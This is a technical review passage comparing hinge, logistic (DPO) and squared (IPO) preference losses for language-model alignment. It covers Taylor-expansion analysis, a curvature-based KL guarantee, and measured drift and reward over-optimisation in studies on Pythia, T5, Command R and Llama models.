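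Near the reference model, where ρ is small, Tang and colleagues approximate each loss with a second-order Taylor expansion:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β E[ρ] + ½f″(0)β² E[ρ²]

Because f′(0) is negative, minimising the linear term widens the margins. The quadratic term penalises movement away from the reference model on the training pairs. Completing the square turns the expansion into an IPO loss with β replaced by βf″(0)/|f′(0)|. For DPO, f″(0) = ¼ and f′(0) = −½, so it initially resembles IPO with half of DPO's β.

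For the hinge, the expansion contains no penalty. The loss is exactly 1 − z around z = 0, so f″(0) is zero and the equivalent IPO target is infinite. The expansion therefore predicts that the margin will grow forever. The kink at z = 1, where the second derivative does not exist, stops this growth. Derivatives at z = 0 contain no information about the kink, because the hinge is identical to the unrestrained linear loss 1 − z until the margin reaches its target.

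The expansion can also mislead for DPO. It predicts that the margin stops growing at z = 2, or 20 nats at β = 0.1, but the slope of DPO's loss there is still −0.12.

Tang and colleagues also use the expansion to compare the offline penalty with the KL penalty in RLHF. If both outputs of every pair were sampled independently from the model being trained, the gradient of E[ρ²] would point in the same direction as the gradient of the reverse KL. With a fixed dataset, the penalty covers only the outputs in the data.

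They use probability distributions on a line to show that reducing the offline penalty can leave the reverse KL large. The reference and data distributions each have three peaks, and training can only slide a copy of the reference distribution left or right. Both penalties are zero when the copy hasn't moved, but the offline penalty also has other low points, some of them far from that position. Close to the reference model the two penalties largely agree, which helps because training starts there.

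### A guarantee that depends on curvature

Agarwal and colleagues ask how close preference training comes to a benchmark model, π*, whose margin on every pair is at the loss's resting point for that pair's level of disagreement. Their theorem is

E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + ½e^R · Cε/c

where π is the trained model and:

- ε is the amount by which π's expected loss exceeds that of π*.
- c measures the curvature of the expected loss around π*.
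- C measures how well the data cover the outputs that π* would write.
- R limits the size of the margins and log-probabilities.

The proof first uses the curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in the margins, with a mean squared error over the data of at most 2ε/c. The coverage coefficient C then extends this bound to outputs sampled from π*, and the last step converts errors in log-probability into a KL divergence.

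The squared loss has a curvature in z of 2 everywhere, while that of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.007 at z = 5. Converting to ρ multiplies these curvatures by β². At β = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits the typical error to 1 nat for the squared loss and to about 17 nats for the logistic loss, using its curvature at z = 5. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss has the better guarantee, although they consider its assumptions about raters less realistic than those of the Bradley–Terry model.

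The theorem is more useful for comparing losses than for predicting results. It assumes no output's log-probability is below −R/4. For the forty-token output with a log-likelihood of about −28, R must be at least 111, which makes e^R about 10⁴⁸. The theorem also doesn't limit drift directly, because it limits the distance to π*, which may be far from the SFT model.

Agarwal and colleagues include SLiC-HF in their general framework, where the cross-entropy term restricts the models that training can choose from. But the theorem doesn't cover SLiC-HF's plain hinge. On unanimous pairs, the hinge is flat above its target, and without curvature there, a small excess loss doesn't guarantee a small error in the margin. A squared hinge is curved below the target but is also flat above it.

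The hinge loss's resting points can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose most but not all raters prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₁ to y₃. The resting point is then z = 1 for each pair, but no model can have all three margins, because the first two add up to 2. The squared loss has a milder version of this problem. If the first two majorities are 90%, the resting points for those pairs are z = 0.8, which implies a margin of 1.6 between y₁ and y₃, but the resting point for that pair, 2η − 1, can't exceed 1. Under the logistic loss, the log-odds add up without contradiction, and the same two majorities imply a 98.8% preference for y₁ over y₃, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

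For a prompt with a single contested pair, the hinge might still allow a similar guarantee. At η = 0.6, the expected loss is V-shaped around z = 1, with slopes of −0.2 on the left and +0.4 on the right, so moving the margin away from 1 in either direction raises the loss. As η approaches 1, the right-hand slope approaches 0, and the hinge loss no longer limits how far the margin goes beyond the target.

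## Measured drift under the three losses

On consistently labelled pairs, the hinge and the squared loss stop at the same margin, while the logistic loss goes further. Two studies measured the KL divergence for all three losses, and neither found that drift followed the margin alone. If it had, a model trained with the relative hinge would have ended up about as far from the SFT model as one trained with IPO, and closer to it than one trained with DPO. Two other studies measured drift in different ways, and one of them did not test a hinge.

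| Study | Models | Hinge | Measure of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | relative, no cross-entropy | reverse KL on the model's own outputs |
| Tang and colleagues | T5 Large | relative, no cross-entropy | reverse KL on the model's own outputs |
| Shi and colleagues | Command R, 7 and 35 billion parameters | raw, per token, with a smoothed anchor | likelihood of preferred outputs, spread of next-token probabilities |
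| Agarwal and colleagues | T5, 770 million parameters | none | margins and likelihoods on training pairs |

### Pythia: the hinge behaved like DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The researchers ran DPO, IPO and the relative hinge at seven values of β each, with one pass over the data (about 720 steps) per run. At the end of training and at four earlier checkpoints, they sampled summaries for 256 held-out posts, estimated the KL divergence from the SFT model and used GPT-4 to compare the samples with the dataset's own summaries. A win rate over 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

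Models over-optimised under all three losses. Their win rates rose with KL at first and then fell. At low values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs produced their best summaries after a quarter of the data, about 180 steps, and then got worse as KL kept rising.

DPO and the hinge performed similarly. IPO generally ended with a lower KL at the same β and lost less quality, and with the largest model it hardly over-optimised. The smallest model drifted much further than the others at the same β under all three losses. DPO and the hinge also over-optimised when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogue preferences, so the pattern is not limited to Pythia or summaries.

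The win rates fit the curve that Gao and colleagues found for RLHF, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data do not determine the curve's shape.

Ordinary training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and the hinge, neither the training loss nor the share of correctly ordered pairs was clearly related to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relationship, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates.

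Some of the drift was towards length, a simple feature. In the DPO runs, a summary's length explained more of its log-ratio to the reference model when the model was small or the KL budget was low. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation.

### T5: one trade-off at different values of β

To know the "true" preferences in their experiment, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on summary comparisons and used it as the gold judge to relabel the training pairs. They then trained a smaller T5 model on the new labels with six losses, including the relative hinge. The appendix gives the size of this "Large" model as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another. Training lasted 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, the judge compared the model's summaries of 256 posts with those of a strong policy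 trained against the same judge.

For every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL. The losses differed in their best β, which was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. For a relative hinge, β = 10 means a target margin of only 0.1 nats.

Tang and colleagues also computed the median KL over the course of training. At small β, the six losses hardly differed. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses had the lowest KL, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses had the highest, and the hinge was in between. The hinge can therefore drift less than DPO, which uses the logistic loss, at the same β, although a median over training does not show how far a run had drifted by the end.

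A second experiment used the original human labels, and a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, and they were about equally good at β = 0.1. For the hinge, this range means target margins of 1 to 10 nats. For most of the losses, the best β was at least ten times lower than under the gold judge. A target margin that works with one set of labels and one judge may therefore be a poor choice with another.

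### Command R: probability outside the top ten tokens

Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models on UltraFeedback, a set of 62,600 pairs of chatbot answers, and on a larger proprietary dataset. They tried six settings of the main hyperparameter for each loss and made a single pass over the data. Their hinge loss averaged log-likelihoods per token, while their DPO and IPO losses summed them, so the three differ in more than shape.

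A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best answers came from models that gave preferred outputs an intermediate likelihood. Under DPO and IPO, very large likelihood gaps between preferred and rejected outputs were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback runs.

Shi and colleagues tracked how the models' next-token probabilities changed by recording the total probability and entropy of the ten most likely tokens at each position. The entropy is highest when all ten tokens are equally likely. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy rose and then fell, often at about the time the answers started to get worse. They infer that the models had begun to concentrate probability on tokens other than those in the preferred outputs.

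Under the hinge, the entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' total probability fell, so probability kept shifting to unlikely tokens. Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-answer. They suggest the different regularisation may explain the contrast with DPO and IPO. The original SLiC-HF loss uses a cross-entropy term, and the relative hinge puts a reference model inside the margin. Their smoothed term does neither, so the same thing may not happen with those two losses.

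Moving a little probability to unlikely tokens can produce a large KL divergence. If the reference model gives a group of tokens a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, and training raises this to 5%, the reverse KL is about 0.15 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 200-token answer. The quality scores would reflect only part of this change, because Shi and colleagues sampled answers only from the most likely tokens that together hold 75% of the probability at each position.

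They also added a supervised term on the preferred outputs to DPO, testing four weights at each of three values of β. The term hardly changed answer quality when it hardly changed the likelihood of preferred outputs, but at some settings it could raise that likelihood too far. Models with a higher likelihood of preferred outputs recalled facts better on two question-answering datasets, but their answers varied less from prompt to prompt. The best weight therefore depends partly on whether the developer wants accurate recall or varied writing.

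### Margins of 73 and 5 nats

Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on Reddit summaries, each with and without a reference model. At regular intervals, a prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra model judged the summaries against the SFT model's. Quality peaked at about 2,000 steps under both losses, then collapsed under the logistic loss but stayed at that level under the squared loss.

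The table gives the average margin in the last training batch. The margin is the log-ratio margin ρ for runs with a reference model and the log-likelihood margin m for runs without one.

| Loss | β | With reference model | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.1 | 73.2 nats | 72.9 nats |
| Squared | 0.5 | 4.7 nats | 4.9 nats |

The margins differ about sixteenfold between the losses, but part of this difference comes from β, because Agarwal and colleagues showed each loss at a β that worked well for it. Multiplied by β, the margins with a reference model are 7.3 and 2.3, a ratio of about three. The squared loss's margin is also higher than expected, since its target at β = 0.5 is 2 nats and the loss pushes larger margins back toward that target. Updates on other pairs may have pushed the margins past the target, or the figure may be an average of their absolute values.

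Both losses made the preferred and rejected outputs less likely. The drop was mild under the squared loss and steep under the logistic loss, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect the steep drop caused the collapse. At a margin of 73 nats and β = 0.1, DPO's weight on a pair's gradient is only about 0.1% of its initial value. With a relative hinge at the same β, the pair's gradient would have been zero beyond 10 nats. It is unknown whether that would have prevented the collapse, and the Pythia results give some reason to doubt it.

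With the squared loss, training with a reference model gave consistently better summaries than training without one. With the logistic loss, the two versions did equally well against the SFT model. In a direct comparison, the judge slightly preferred the version without a reference model at first. It strongly preferred the version with one after about 5,000 steps, but both had collapsed by then. For each loss, the final margins were almost the same with and without the reference model, so including it did little to limit them.

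### Drift on the pairs and on the model's own outputs

Agarwal and colleagues report margins from training pairs, whereas reverse KL is an average over the trained model's own outputs. Let L(y) be the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and let the log-ratio margin ρ be L(y+) − L(y−). The offline penalty in the Taylor expansion of the preference losses is the average of ½ρ² over the dataset.

Tang and colleagues recorded the penalty and the KL while training with the squared loss. In the range where the two rose together, the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30 nats. They conclude that the KL varies far more, although both ranges span a factor of 100. If the pairs were independent samples from the trained model and the drift were small, the KL would be about half the penalty, but it was about ten times the penalty. At the top of the range, the margin of a typical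 pair had moved by about 2.5 nats, while the KL on the model's own outputs was about 30. At small β, where the penalty grew quickly, the two no longer rose together.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, analyse the penalty for pairs sampled from the reference model. Its gradient can be written as

2 · E_ref[(L(y) − L̄) ∇log π(y|x)]

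where L̄ is the average of L over the reference model's outputs, which equals minus the forward KL. Nguyen and colleagues split this into two terms and blame the one with the forward KL, because on its own it pushes down the likelihood of all the data. But the two terms together only compare each output with the average. Gradient descent lowers outputs whose log-ratio is above L̄ and raises those below it. If every output of the reference model loses 30% of its probability, all the log-ratios fall equally and the penalty stays at zero, wherever the lost probability goes.

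In an example with four possible outputs, Nguyen and colleagues found that the penalty's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the reverse KL's when β was high, but could point in an opposing direction when β was very low. The penalty is therefore least reliable once the model has moved far from the reference, which is when a limit on drift matters most.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by π(y+)π(y−)/(π_ref(y+)π_ref(y−)), capped so that a few pairs don't dominate. This weight corrects for the difference between the outputs in the data and those the model now writes. It also shrinks when both outputs become less likely. If each output's log-likelihood has fallen by 5 nats, the weight is about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no effect. Unlike the hinge's cutoff, the weighted loss depends on the level of the two likelihoods as well as the gap between them.

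Nguyen and colleagues tested the weighted DPO loss on Llama 3.2 3B with Reddit summaries that a gold reward model had labelled. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO over-optimised, while the weighted version levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats and kept its quality. At β = 0.1, the weighted version drifted further than the other methods but still produced better summaries. How much a given amount of drift helps therefore depends on where the probability goes.

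Results also depend on which dataset outputs a study measures. In the DPO experiments on company filings, Yuan measured the KL divergence on correct answers to the extraction task. It rose from 0.022 nats per token at an early checkpoint to 0.083, then stayed level while the margin kept growing. Drift was slight by this measure, yet the same training caused the large loss of routing accuracy.

### Why a hinge that stops can still drift like DPO

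The easiest explanation to test is that β does not mean the same thing in all three losses, but this does not account for the hinge's drift. If it did, the hinge would have had a lower KL than DPO at equal β in the Pythia runs, and it did not. Unequal targets could still explain why IPO drifted less than both. In the paper's formula, the squared loss has the same target as the hinge, but if the runs used the usual form of IPO, its target was half as large.

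The trade-off curves of Tang and colleagues show that comparing the losses by KL instead of β removes most of the differences. Gorbatovski and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with newer models. When they tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method, the advantages reported in earlier papers often disappeared. IPO and the other alternatives then did about as well as DPO or worse. The study did not include a hinge loss.

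Short training explains more, because in a single pass the hinge can only skip pairs that other updates have already carried past the target. Below the target, the hinge keeps more of its initial push than the other losses do. Halfway to a margin of 1/β, it still has all of its push, while DPO has 76% and IPO's squared loss has 50%. A run that ends before most pairs reach their targets could therefore leave the hinge level with DPO, with IPO behind both, as in the Pythia results.

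The optimiser may add to this effect. The Pythia runs used RMSProp, which rescales updates much as Adam does. When half the pairs in a batch have met the margin and contribute no gradient, RMSProp partly compensates by enlarging the updates from the other half. The hinge would then slow the model's drift much less than one would expect from the share of saturated pairs.

Short training cannot be the whole explanation. KL depended clearly on β for all three losses. If no pair had reached its target, the hinge loss would have stayed linear throughout training, and RMSProp would have largely cancelled the effect of β. Many pairs must therefore have reached their targets at the higher values of β. Tang and colleagues also trained for much longer, probably about seven passes through the data if they used their usual batch size of 32, and still found little difference between the losses at small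 β. The deciding factor seems to be the length of training relative to the target margin, which is very large at small β.

Disagreement between raters would produce the same ranking. If half the pairs have a 60% majority and half a 90% majority, the average resting margin at β = 0.1 is 13 nats under the logistic loss, 10 under the hinge and 5 under the squared loss. With unanimous labels, the hinge and squared losses would have the same resting margin. The two KL studies fit this prediction loosely. The hinge behaved like DPO with human labels and fell between DPO and IPO with labels from a single model. But the studies also differ in their models, training lengths and values of β, so the labels may not explain the different results.

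Like the hinge, the truncated quadratic loss never pulls a margin back, yet its KL in the T5 runs was about as low as the squared loss's. The squared loss therefore probably didn't keep drift low by pulling margins back. The two quadratic losses have the same shape below the target, where the push weakens as the margin grows. Under both, when there is disagreement, the margin settles at a lower value as the majority gets smaller. The hinge lacks both properties, so its sharp corner may be a disadvantage for limiting drift.

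Over-optimisation can occur without disagreement in the labels. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, a given number of comparisons sets the same upper limit on the true reward whether or not the labels are noisy. With 92,000 comparisons, drift beyond about 12 nats cannot raise that limit. Tang and colleagues also found over-optimisation when one model supplied all the labels.

Probability can also move to outputs outside the pairs, because the two likelihoods in a pair can rise or fall together while the margin stays satisfied. This explains how a model can drift far after most of its pairs have stopped contributing gradient, and the falling top-ten probability in the Command R runs is consistent with it. But IPO also lets the two likelihoods move together, and it drifted less than the hinge in both KL studies. This freedom can therefore account for drift under every loss, but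 it doesn't by itself explain the hinge's similarity to DPO.

SLiC-HF relies on the cross-entropy term to restrain drift, but both KL studies omitted it. Their results show what a relative hinge does without that term. They provide little evidence about SLiC-HF as published, which also uses a different hinge.

Results from DPO suggest that the cross-entropy term would help less than its role in SLiC implies. Nguyen and colleagues tested DPO with a supervised term as a baseline. At β = 0.01 it still over-optimised: its summaries were best after 30% to 40% of the training data, and KL rose afterwards. On dialogue preferences at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. These results may not fully carry over to SLiC, because DPO keeps pushing preferred and rejected responses apart throughout training, which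 competes with the supervised term. In SLiC, only the cross-entropy term acts on a pair that has met its margin.

Deng and colleagues include the full SLiC loss among their baselines, but a win rate does not measure how much the cross-entropy term limits the model's drift. Measuring that would require KL values at several settings of λ.
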